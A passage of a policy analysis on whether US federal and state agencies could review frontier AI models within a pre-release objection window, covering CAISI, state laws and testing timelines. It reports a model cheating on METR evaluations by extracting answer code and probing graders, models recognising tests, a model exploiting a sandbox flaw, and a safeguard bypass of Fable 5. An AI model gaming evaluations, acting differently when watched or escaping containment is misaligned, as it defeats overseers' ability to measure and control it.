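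The White House has also restricted what CAISI can tell the public. In May it had CAISI take down an announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's AI company. In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration put Executive Order 14409 into effect. CAISI continued to test models internally. The halt was meant to be temporary, so an assessment dated after June on NIST's website would not necessarily contradict it. But the halt seems to have outlasted its stated purpose. Officials announced in August that the order's framework was ready, and in November ABC News still described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research.

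The halt on publishing doesn't directly slow a review, and may save the days that staff would spend preparing a public version. But developers can't learn from earlier cases what evidence CAISI expects, so they are more likely to send a file that leaves questions open. Outsiders can't tell whether a review that finished on time was also thorough. CAISI may also find it harder to recruit, because many researchers want to publish their work. NIST has a reason to want the halt lifted, since it measures CAISI's performance by the number of reports CAISI publishes.

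The change of name probably matters least, because staff will lose some time to new paperwork but the tests stay the same. President Trump began calling AI "super intelligence" in September, and by the end of that month NIST had put the term at the top of its general AI page, *Super intelligence* (2017). CAISI became CAISSI soon afterwards. H.R. 9363 would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

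A change in who supervises CAISI could affect reviews much more. According to the broadcaster CNA, the news site The Information reported on 12 October that the White House planned to move three senior CAISI officials there. They would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited the two to help manage CAISI six months earlier. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office.

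In an organisation of a few dozen people, three senior officials are a large share of those who can check a difficult result. If they spend their time briefing the White House, the remaining staff will take longer to finish a review. Informal reporting also makes it unclear who has the final say. If the acting director wants to object on day 58 and Cairncross still disagrees when the window closes, the default rule determines the outcome.

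### What closeness to the White House could bring

Supporters of closer ties think they could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The June export order on Anthropic's models supports their view. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take it offline, Transformer reports, but its results had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among officials, advisers and business leaders with access to the president. CAISI also had little part in the administration's decisions to delay and then approve GPT-5.6. If CAISI's senior staff had worked closely with the officials involved in the Anthropic decision, they might at least have shown them the test results beforehand.

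A White House official gave The Information a similar reason for the move, saying that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to where AI decisions are made. Under an objection window, the move could save days at the end of a review, but it would do little to help with testing, which depends on staff and access to the model.

Kratsios has supported more resources for CAISI but has few of his own to share, since his office has a budget of $8 million and 33 posts (House Science Committee, 2026). Congress would have to approve any new appropriation. But IFP points out that NIST's leaders could move money from the flexible part of its main research account, and that the Commerce Department has a fund for one-off investments. An ally in the White House might persuade them to use that money. In November ABC News still gave CAISI's annual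 allocation as $10 million, so any increase from his support had yet to appear.

Critics worry that White House officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped to see nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in charge. Political control could well end a review early if officials cleared a model before the testers had finished. Meeting the deadline would then not show that the review had been done well.

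### Dividing the work with the security agencies

Under Order 14409, the NSA director decides which models the voluntary framework covers. CAISI's role is less clear. CNA says CAISI has a role in the framework, and Transformer had earlier reported that it would be "crucial". But a national security memo that the White House published in June mentions security officials, and not CAISI, in its section on AI threats. According to the Wall Street Journal, some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

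In October, Trump announced another coordinating body, the Super Intelligence Force. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and three officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the War Department and the federal personnel office. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department. The force reports to the president and his chief of staff, so it could become one more office whose officials expect a say in important cases.

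The work could sensibly be divided among three bodies. CAISI knows the developers and has experience testing their models, so it could run the main evaluation. The NSA's specialists in breaking into and defending computer networks could judge whether a hacking skill found in testing would work against a well-defended target. They also know how foreign attackers operate and have secure premises for classified work. The National Cyber Director's office, which coordinates cyber policy across the government, could decide which agency leads and warn those that need to prepare. Because it is a policy office, it could not take over much of the testing.

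None of this covers biology or chemistry. IFP expects CAISI to develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers with the Department of Homeland Security or the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories also have classified computing facilities. A full review of one model could therefore involve four or five agencies.

Each agency that joins a review needs access to the model and people with the right clearances. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect power grids, banks and other essential services, still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release, according to IFP. Secrecy could cause further delay, because officials might be unable to tell a developer enough to fix a weakness that the NSA found by classified methods. Agencies could settle many of these questions in advance with a standing agreement on who leads, who receives the model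 and who signs the decision. If they began negotiating only when a notice arrived, they could easily use up a 30-day window.

### What would be enough

Estimates of what CAISI needs range from $20 million to more than $150 million a year, largely because they cover different work. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, gives the highest estimate and proposes a much larger "CAISI+".

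| Proposal | Amount a year | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | Roughly CAISI's present work, with a basis in law |
| IFP, "limited" version | $26 million | Core tests of new American and foreign models for the gravest risks, and basic standards |
| President's 2027 request | $27 million | 34 more posts, more rapid tests and published evaluations |
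| IFP, "equipped" version | $84 million | All the tasks that the administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 gives CAISI |
| Obernolte | About $100 million | A longer list of duties |
| FAS | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up | 80 to 150 technical staff, secure computing, safety research and emergency advice to the president |

The $20 million in H.R. 9363 reflects a House spending limit more than an estimate of what CAISI needs. Transformer explains that a House rule stops bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which is $20 million for CAISI. The Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in June. The bill would only authorise the spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects that the bill would let CAISI continue much as now, only "a little bit better,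 and a little bit more".

Obernolte called $20 million insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew that amendment as well because he could not yet say exactly how much CAISI needed. A broader draft bill he wrote with Representative Lori Trahan would also authorise $100 million, move CAISI out of NIST, and have it license and oversee independent organisations that audit AI models. Some of the $100 million would pay for that oversight, so Congress can't use the figure to work out how much CAISI would need to test every model itself.

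IFP explains its numbers in the most detail. Of the $84 million, $24.6 million would go to developing tests and standards and $13.7 million to running tests and monitoring the AI field. Another $10.2 million would pay for sharing the results and working with industry and other countries, and $3.5 million for bringing outside expertise into government. The remaining $32 million or so covers support staff, overheads, contractors and computing. An agency that only had to review notices could do without some of this spending, though it would still need good tests. IFP expects tests to last many years without major changes, which would let engineers move from building tests to running them. That seems optimistic for AI agents, whose abilities have changed a great deal within months.

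FAS proposes spending more because it wants the government to be able to hold the most sensitive models on its own computers. Some tests require a model's weights, and anyone who stole them could run the model without its developer's safeguards. FAS therefore proposes a facility that has no connection to outside networks and could withstand attacks by other governments. The computing would be modest, perhaps 128 to 512 advanced chips, but FAS expected full capacity to take at least 18 months. Even with immediate funding, CAISI+ would not be ready for notices that arrived in 2027.

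None of these figures appears to be based on a statutory deadline. IFP and FAS estimated the cost of a year's programme of work, and Obernolte based his figure on the range of CAISI's duties. A deadline would probably raise the cost, because the agency would need enough staff for its busiest month, not just an average one. A team that takes a month to test a model, and can test only one at a time, could handle 12 a year. But if three notices arrived on 1 March, it would finish the third at the end of May, a month too late for a 60-day window. To meet the deadline, it would need either extra testers who would be idle for much of the year or a way to borrow testers at short notice. IFP mentions loans of staff from other agencies, but considers them a piecemeal solution that could not sustain even its limited version of CAISI.

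## State agencies in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have each chosen an office to receive safety filings from frontier developers, but none of their laws requires developers to wait for an answer. Each law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts its heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

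The document most like a notice is the transparency report, in which a large developer summarises how it assessed a new model's catastrophic risks and what it found. New York's law requires the developer to publish the report "before, or concurrently with" release. California requires an identical report, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A developer can therefore publish it at launch, leaving officials no time to read it beforehand. Most of the information sent directly to state offices concerns incidents and the risks of models that developers use internally. An office could reliably collect all of this without employing anyone able to judge whether a risk assessment is sound.

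### California

Under California's SB 53, developers send incident reports and confidential summaries of catastrophic risk to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. The Attorney General enforces the law and takes whistleblower complaints. The Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions each year.

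The governor's 2026–27 budget proposed 11 posts for this work. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) includes the OES request, and the California State Assembly's *Hearing Agenda* (2026) includes the Attorney General's. A second agenda from the same Senate committee (2026) covers the Department of Technology.

| Agency | Posts | Money | Work |
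|---|---|---|---|
| OES | 2 | $618,000 a year | Setting up channels for incident reports and risk summaries |
| Attorney General | 8 | $2.2 million, then $2.1 million a year | Enforcement, whistleblower complaints and a report to the legislature |
| Department of Technology | 1 | $360,000 once for temporary staff and consultants, besides the post | Reviewing definitions, assessing risks, consulting experts and an annual report |

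Committee staff recommended approving the Department of Technology's request but left the other two open in March and April, so the final budget may differ.

OES would add the two posts to a staff of 1,914. In the same budget, it sought three posts to help cities and counties plan for pets in evacuations. The AI funding comes to $309,000 a post, so some of it presumably pays for the reporting system. Two people could run that system, notice a missing form and pass on an urgent report, but they could hardly cover biology, cyber security and model evaluation. The request does not mention a specialist in any of these fields. OES does oversee the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which might help if a developer reported the theft of a model's weights. Because of late amendments, the fiscal analysis of SB 53 left out the agency's costs, so legislators had no estimate of them when they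 passed the bill.

The Attorney General would have more people, but the request doesn't give the number of engineers or scientists among them. The Department of Justice expects to spend $250,000 on outside consultants with "deep technical expertise" for investigations and enforcement. For cases under a separate law on social media warnings, it expects to pay computer scientists and similar experts $500 to $1,000 an hour. At those rates, $250,000 would cover 250 to 500 hours, or roughly six to 12 weeks of one expert's full-time work. That might be enough for a single investigation, but it would not keep a specialist available whenever a developer had a new model ready.

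The department said it lacked the legal and technical resources to evaluate disclosures and detect violations at the scale needed to enforce a law on labelling AI-made images, video and audio. Checking a label is much simpler than judging whether a developer properly tested if its model could help someone make biological weapons. To address this shortage, a 2025 bill proposed a permanent programme to build AI expertise within the department, as described in the California Assembly Appropriations Committee's *SB 69 (McNerney)* (2025).

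The department usually acts through the courts, which is also slow. It expects each case against illegal online gambling to take around three years. An AI case could move faster, but officials with 60 days to object would need a decision procedure very different from ordinary litigation.

The Department of Technology's task comes closest to technical review, because the department must assess the risks that frontier models pose to the state and its residents. The department asked for one information technology manager, who would also coordinate with three other parts of the government. The law also requires the department to follow international standards and consult academics, companies and civil society groups each year. The first report is due on 1 January 2027, six months after the start of the budget year. For another new team, the department planned to advertise posts by August 2026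 and complete hiring between September and January. If the AI manager were hired on the same timetable, they might arrive just as the report was due, and consultants would have to do much of the work.

California has considered a stronger regulator. A version of SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have created a division to review developers' annual certification reports and charge fees for its work, according to LegiPlex. SB 53 is much narrower. An analysis published by the California Legislature calls its approach "very light-touch" and says it relies mainly on transparency to hold developers accountable. Eleven posts may be a reasonable number for that purpose, but they would not adequately support an objection window.

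### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* describes the office as "as-yet-unnamed".

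To operate a frontier model in New York, a large developer must file a disclosure statement with this office and pay its share of the costs. WXXI News reported in October that developers would have to register from November 2026. The Act, published as the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, does not include that date, but a developer already operating in New York would need to file before January to be covered on the first day. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. The developer renews it every two years, or sooner if the ownership or other details change. A clerk could check the whole statement because it contains nothing about what a model can do.

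This filing is the only one under the three laws that resembles a precondition for release, and it is a weak one. The office can fine a developer $1,000 for each day without a statement, plus any unpaid share of costs. The Attorney General can separately seek up to $1 million for a first failure to file a required document, and up to $3 million for each later failure. In the invented example at the start, the developer earns $2 million a day from a new model, so a $1 million penalty would equal half a day's sales. Once a developer has filed and paid, the office has no power under the Act to hold back a release.

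Developers send the office two kinds of filing with technical content: summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another agreed schedule, and reports of critical safety incidents. They have 72 hours to report an incident to the office. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office has to review developers' incident reports. For the risk summaries, the Act requires only a confidential channel and limits on who may see them, so the office would seem to comply if it stored them safely and never analysed them.

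There may also be few incident reports, because the definition is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The only other incidents that count are catastrophic harm and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. In November, the EU AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about escapes from test environments. Unless someone was hurt, those escapes would probably count only if they involved such deception. An office that receives two or three reports a year will learn little from them about how to judge a new model.

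New York's funding is more promising than California's. DFS divides the office's running costs, direct and indirect, among the large developers, so the office should depend less on the state's general budget. The Act sets no number of staff and requires no technical posts, so DFS can largely decide the office's size. The developers could easily afford a capable office. Hiring 20 specialists at $350,000 each, the full cost that the Institute for Progress assumes for technical staff at CAISI, would cost $7 million a year. Divided equally among five developers, that is $1.4 million each, or less than 0.3% of revenue for the smallest company that could qualify. However, DFS may charge them only for administering the Act, so legislators would have to add pre-release review to the Act before DFS could bill for it.

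The office can make some changes itself. It may consider rules that require more reporting, including rules that developers send it their safety frameworks, which describe how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. This would give reviewers useful background before a notice arrived. But the power concerns information and probably doesn't let the office make a developer wait.

### What a financial supervisor could bring

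New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) has collected filings, handled confidential information and charged industry for years, so it will not have to invent a system for doing so for AI. It also enforces a cybersecurity regulation for the companies it supervises, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Staff who can judge whether a bank controls access to its systems could ask an AI developer sensible questions about who can copy a model's weights.

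Under RAISE, a large developer that breaks its own safety framework commits a violation. The habits of bank examination should also help regulators find these violations, because examiners spend much of their time comparing what a company does with what its written policies require. If a framework requires a second round of biology tests after any major change to a model, an examiner with no scientific training could ask for the test dates and find that the second round never happened.

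The same examiner would struggle to judge whether the tests were hard enough. Banks keep accounts under common rules, so a supervisor can compare them. RAISE lets each developer define its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and two companies may measure the same danger differently. Experience in financial supervision therefore helps with checking procedures but is of little help in reviewing a safety argument on paper, unless DFS also hires people who have tested models.

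The Act also omits much of what makes bank examination effective. It gives the office no express power to inspect a developer or test its models. Bank supervisors can usually plan examinations months ahead, but reviewers of notices could not.

### Illinois

Like California, Illinois chose an emergency agency. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security will administer SB 315 from January 2027, in consultation with the Attorney General. Large developers will send it risk summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Developers must report critical incidents to the agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours. As in New York, the limit is 24 hours for an imminent danger to life, and that report goes to the appropriate authority. The agency must also run the reporting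 channels and issue guidance, according to BillTrack50.

If six companies qualified as large developers, the agency would receive about 24 summaries a year, which a small team could file and read. An emergency agency also seems a sensible place to report an imminent danger, since it knows whom to alert. Deciding whether a model is safe to release is a different job, and a flood or tornado could draw the agency's managers away during a review.

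The Illinois law's main innovation is an annual independent audit of each large developer, beginning in 2028. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in frontier model safety, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explains any deviations and recommends improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's "internal controls", a term the law does not define (DLA Piper, 2026). The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

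The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted version and send it to the agency and the Attorney General. That delay alone is as long as the shortest proposed objection window. The developer keeps the unredacted report. If it removed the details of a biology test for security reasons, even expert officials would need the unredacted report to judge the test.

### Whether private auditors add capacity

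Private auditors avoid some of the problems that make public offices hard to staff. Developers pay for the audits, so the state doesn't have to fund them, and auditing firms can offer higher salaries than civil service pay scales allow. Auditors can also look inside the company, which officials cannot do with only a written summary. California has also turned to outside auditors, with SB 813 and AB 1405, both signed in September 2026.

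An audit like the one in Illinois still differs from a review because it covers a year of a company's conduct, while a notice concerns one model. Suppose an auditor finishes in November and the developer files a notice for a new model on 1 March. The audit shows whether the company followed its procedures last year, which is useful background, but the auditor has never seen the new model. A developer could also pass the audit by following a lax framework.

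It is also unclear whether there will be enough auditors. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that the 2028 start leaves about a year and a half to build the expertise. An earlier version of California's SB 53 delayed audits until 2030 to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law dropped the audit requirement.

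The audits would require few specialists, but those specialists would be hard to find. If an audit took four specialists two months, six audits would take 48 person-months, or four full-time staff over a year. If all six developers wanted their audits in the same quarter, the auditors would need 16 specialists. That would be a small team for a large accounting firm, but it is a substantial group in this field, equal to about two-fifths of the AI Office's safety unit. Auditing firms would recruit from the same pool as the public offices, and every evaluator they hired away would reduce a public office's capacity to review.

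The independence rules are sensible, but they shrink the pool further. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Some specialists who have worked for a developer may still own shares in it. Developers also use outside evaluators to test models before release. If one of these evaluators later audited the developer's safety procedures, it might have to judge how the developer had handled the evaluator's own test results.

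Auditors would help most with an objection window if the law required developers to include an audit report on each new model in the notice. The auditor could then do most of the work during pre-notification, and officials would spend the window questioning the report. The three states could also share the task, since the same companies would file in all of them and New York's office may already pass incident reports and risk summaries to other governments. Someone in public service would still need the expertise to recognise a weak audit. If checking each model's audit took 40 hours, the $250,000 that California's Department of Justice expects to spend on consultants would cover six to 12 models a year, provided it didn't need the consultants for a court case.

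## How long government tests of frontier models have taken

CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on 8 July 2026, 22 days after the model's release. Few other government tests have published start and end dates. This one suggests that a practised team can run a standard set of tests well within a 60-day objection window. But CAISI could start without permission because the model was free for anyone to download, and its tests left open some questions that a regulator would want answered before a release.

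CAISI has done far more testing than it has described in public. In May, it announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. That is about two a month since its first agreements with developers in 2024. CAISI did not explain what it counts as one evaluation, so this rate does not establish that it could handle a steady flow of notices. Several of the 40 could concern successive versions of the same model, or only its hacking skills, and the total seems to include tests done after release.

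### Tests with published dates

American and British officials first tested frontier models together in late 2024, when CAISI (then called the US AI Safety Institute) and its British counterpart, AISI, examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. NIST lists both tests as joint pre-deployment evaluations. They are a poor guide to how long testing takes now, because models could do much less then. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* says that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks.

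Later tests give a better idea of how long testing takes. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, in April 2026, and *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) describes its work on GLM-5.2. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and UK AISI's results were public by 14 April, when *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) discussed them. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the institute tested a newer version a month later. For comparison, the table includes a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do.

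| Model and tester | Start of access | Result | What the testers examined | Access | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI | April 2026 at the latest | Published 1 May | Hacking, software, science, reasoning and maths | Public weights on CAISI's servers | One score estimated from part of the tasks |
| GLM-5.2, CAISI | 16 June 2026 at the earliest | Completed 8 July, published 17 July | Hacking, software, science, maths, agent security and safeguards | Public weights on CAISI's servers | Attacks on safeguards used prompts only |
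| Mythos Preview, UK AISI | No date given | Public by 14 April 2026 | Hacking puzzles and two simulated networks | Early access from Anthropic | No active defenders in the networks |
| Newer Mythos Preview, UK AISI, in Shah | No date given | Published 13 May 2026 | The same two networks | Newer version from Anthropic | As above, presumably |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, METR | No date given | Published 26 June 2026 | Long software tasks | Final version, a "railfree" version and raw reasoning | Cheating made the main measurement unreliable |

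The available dates give a useful estimate of testing time only for the two Chinese models. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro within one calendar month and GLM-5.2 within 22 days. Testers may have had the other three models for a week or for two months. Publishing results soon after launch doesn't show that testing was short, because it could have begun long before the public knew the model existed.

CAISI published the GLM-5.2 assessment about five weeks after officials reportedly told it to stop publishing. That instruction may have covered only American models. This would explain why the best available dates are for models that no American regulator would have to approve.

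### Days of access and days of work

A review window is measured in calendar days, which don't show how many staff days an agency has to pay for. The 22 days from 16 June to 8 July 2026 included about 15 federal working days. Four people working only on GLM-5.2 from the day of its release would have spent about 60 staff days on it. If they had started a week late and given it half their time, the total would have been about 20. CAISI has not published the size of the team, so both totals are guesses.

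In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that testers spent "thousands of hours in total", over a period of weeks, attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. If the total was 4,000 hours, it would equal 500 eight-hour working days, or 25 people working for four weeks. The US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams shared this work, but Anthropic didn't say how much each did. The governments' share could have been anything from a few weeks of one person's time to most of the total.

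Few test reports include how much staff time the testing took, probably because most readers care more about the model. A regulator planning for an objection window would need those figures more than additional benchmark scores.

### Where the time goes

Testing can't begin until the testers have the right version of the model on a suitable system. For an unreleased American model, the developer has to set up access, often to more than one version. CAISI often receives models with reduced or no safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. Its agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where staff need clearances and approved computers. Getting access can take longer than everything that follows, as the EU's five-month wait for Mythos showed.

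The testers then adapt their harness, the software that gives a model its tasks and tools and records what it does. For GLM-5.2, CAISI rebuilt ExploitBench to run in its usual testing framework. In this public test, a model tries to turn known browser flaws into working attacks. CAISI also reproduced the developer's own scores on two other tests to rule out mistakes in its setup. Without a prompt that Z.ai supplied, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on the maths tests. If a regulator skipped these checks, it might conclude that a model lacked a dangerous skill when the harness had caused the low score.

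Even with a sound harness, testers have to work to draw out everything a model can do, which the field calls elicitation. Much of that work is letting the model keep trying. UK AISI allowed Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, for each attack on a simulated network, and its results were still improving at that limit. In ExploitGym, a test of attacking real software flaws, OpenAI's model succeeded on 24.9% of the tasks with two hours for each and on 33.7% with six, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026). Testers therefore have no obvious stopping point and must decide how much time and money a plausible attacker would spend.

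Long attempts take calendar time even when nobody has to watch them. One of UK AISI's simulated networks, "The Last Ones", involves a 32-step attack that the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. If a slower future model took two days per attempt, ten attempts in a row would take 20 days of a 30-day window, but a tester with enough computing power could run them in parallel and finish in two days. A developer could lengthen the test without denying testers access by limiting how many requests they could send at once.

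Grading is quick if a computer can recognise success, for example when the model has to retrieve a hidden code from the system it is attacking. Biology answers are harder to grade, because someone with laboratory experience may have to judge whether the instructions would work. CAISI avoided this with GLM-5.2 by measuring whether the model answered sensitive biological questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were accurate. That is a reasonable way to compare safeguards, but it doesn't show whether the model would help anyone make a weapon, which would take longer to find out.

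If the tests find a weakness, the developer may strengthen the safeguards, and the testers then have to repeat part of the work. The model can also change. Shah reports that the newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. The earlier version had never completed Cooling Tower. If a regulator had approved the earlier version, the result it relied on would have been out of date within about a month. A law could require the developer to freeze the model when it files its notice, but it would also have to say how much retesting a later change requires.

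Writing up the results also takes time. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 assessment nine days after completing it, which is almost a third of a 30-day window. METR had to let OpenAI's communications and legal staff review its report before publication. A regulator could save time by writing only a short internal memo if it planned to let the model through. An objection would need fuller reasons, since the developer might challenge it in court.

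### What automation saves

Automation has shortened the middle of this process most. Once a test runs in a standard harness, staff can use it on the next model with few changes. CAISI used software to search for attacks tailored to GLM-5.2, and other AI models to grade GLM-5.2's replies to dangerous requests. Companies run automated attacks on a much larger scale. OpenAI used about 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours on them before GPT-5.6's general release (the A100 is an older Nvidia chip). On 512 chips, the most that the Federation of American Scientists proposed for an expanded CAISI, the same work would take 57 days if each chip matched an A100. With newer chips three times as fast, it would take 19 days.

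CAISI also saves time by estimating results it hasn't measured in full. It uses item response theory, a method from school testing that puts the ability of a model, θ, and the difficulty of a task, δ, on a single scale. The probability that the model completes the task is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty matches its ability, and about a 73% chance if the task is one unit easier. From a model's results on some tasks, CAISI can estimate its ability, θ, and predict its results on the rest. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on only part of a set of hacking puzzles and used this method to estimate a score of 32% for the whole set.

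This works well for ranking models by general ability. It is less suited to a safety review, because it assumes that whatever makes a task hard for one model also makes it hard for others. A model with mediocre hacking skills overall but an unexpected talent for attacking power grids would break that assumption. A reviewer would still have to run the relevant tests to find such a talent.

### New problems for testers

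Testers spend some of the time saved checking whether the results are genuine. METR detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In other tasks, it hid code in its draft submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it.

METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours (with a range from 13 to 11,400) if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these estimates robust. It still judged that the model was below OpenAI's "Critical" level for self-improvement, but it based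 that partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the general trend in AI progress.

An official who got such results on day 50 might not have time to repair the tasks and rerun them in the ten days left, and relying on the developer's own scores instead would defeat much of the purpose of independent testing. The problem is common enough that NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page features a research post on cheating in agent evaluations.

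Models can also recognise when they are being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, which raises the possibility that a model behaves better in tests than in use. Testers can make their tasks more realistic and read the model's reasoning for signs of suspicion, but both require skilled people. METR was fairly reassured because the model's bad behaviour was easy to see. It would worry more about a later model that behaved well, since training might have taught that model to avoid detection. METR believes that ruling this out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-deployment evaluation doesn't provide. Another 30 days of testing with the same access would not help.

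Other delays come from the models' growing skill. UK AISI expects simulated networks without defences to become too easy to show differences between the best models, so it plans to build networks with active monitoring and staff who respond to attacks. It can build these before a notice arrives if it correctly anticipates what the next model can do, but that is difficult. The institute has twice shortened its estimate of how long hacking capabilities take to double, from eight months to 4.7, and recent models exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

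Testing a model that is good at hacking can also be dangerous. Anthropic disclosed that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated system meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the company paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened containment after an earlier episode. If such a pause happened during an objection window, the law would need to stop the clock, or the regulator would lose days through no fault of its own.

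### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In the summer of 2026 the US government held up two releases without any fixed window. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Three days later the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to switch both off. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic attributes the controls to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards.

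The administration believed that Amazon and five other companies had found a bypass that gave access to the stronger model's full hacking abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic tested the same technique on other models and found that many weaker ones, including a rival's, could identify the same software flaws. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also described the capabilities in Amazon's report as far from cutting-edge. The published evidence seems to support Anthropic more than the administration. But the letter Anthropic received on 12 June gave no specific details of the government's concern, so officials may have known something they kept secret.

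Anthropic responded by training a new classifier, a smaller AI model that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

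But when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited an evaluation by a different office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him on "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach the wrong users. Transformer reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. CAISI's retest may have given them a technical reason for restoring access, which they already wanted.

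Still, the case gives a rough estimate of 18 days at most for finding a weakness, repairing it and testing again, with the company's whole attention on the problem and two of its most important products offline. If testers found a similar weakness on day 40 of a 60-day window, an equally fast repair and retest would finish on day 58. In a 30-day window, a weakness found on day 15 would take until day 33, three days after the window closed.

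### The delay of GPT-5.6

GPT-5.6 came closer to an ordinary pre-release review. In late June, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials were concerned about the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick reportedly wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

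OpenAI planned to give 20 partners access, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving them customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026). CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a source said on 7 July that the administration had agreed to a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model on 9 July. A White House official denied that the government had given any approval, saying the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

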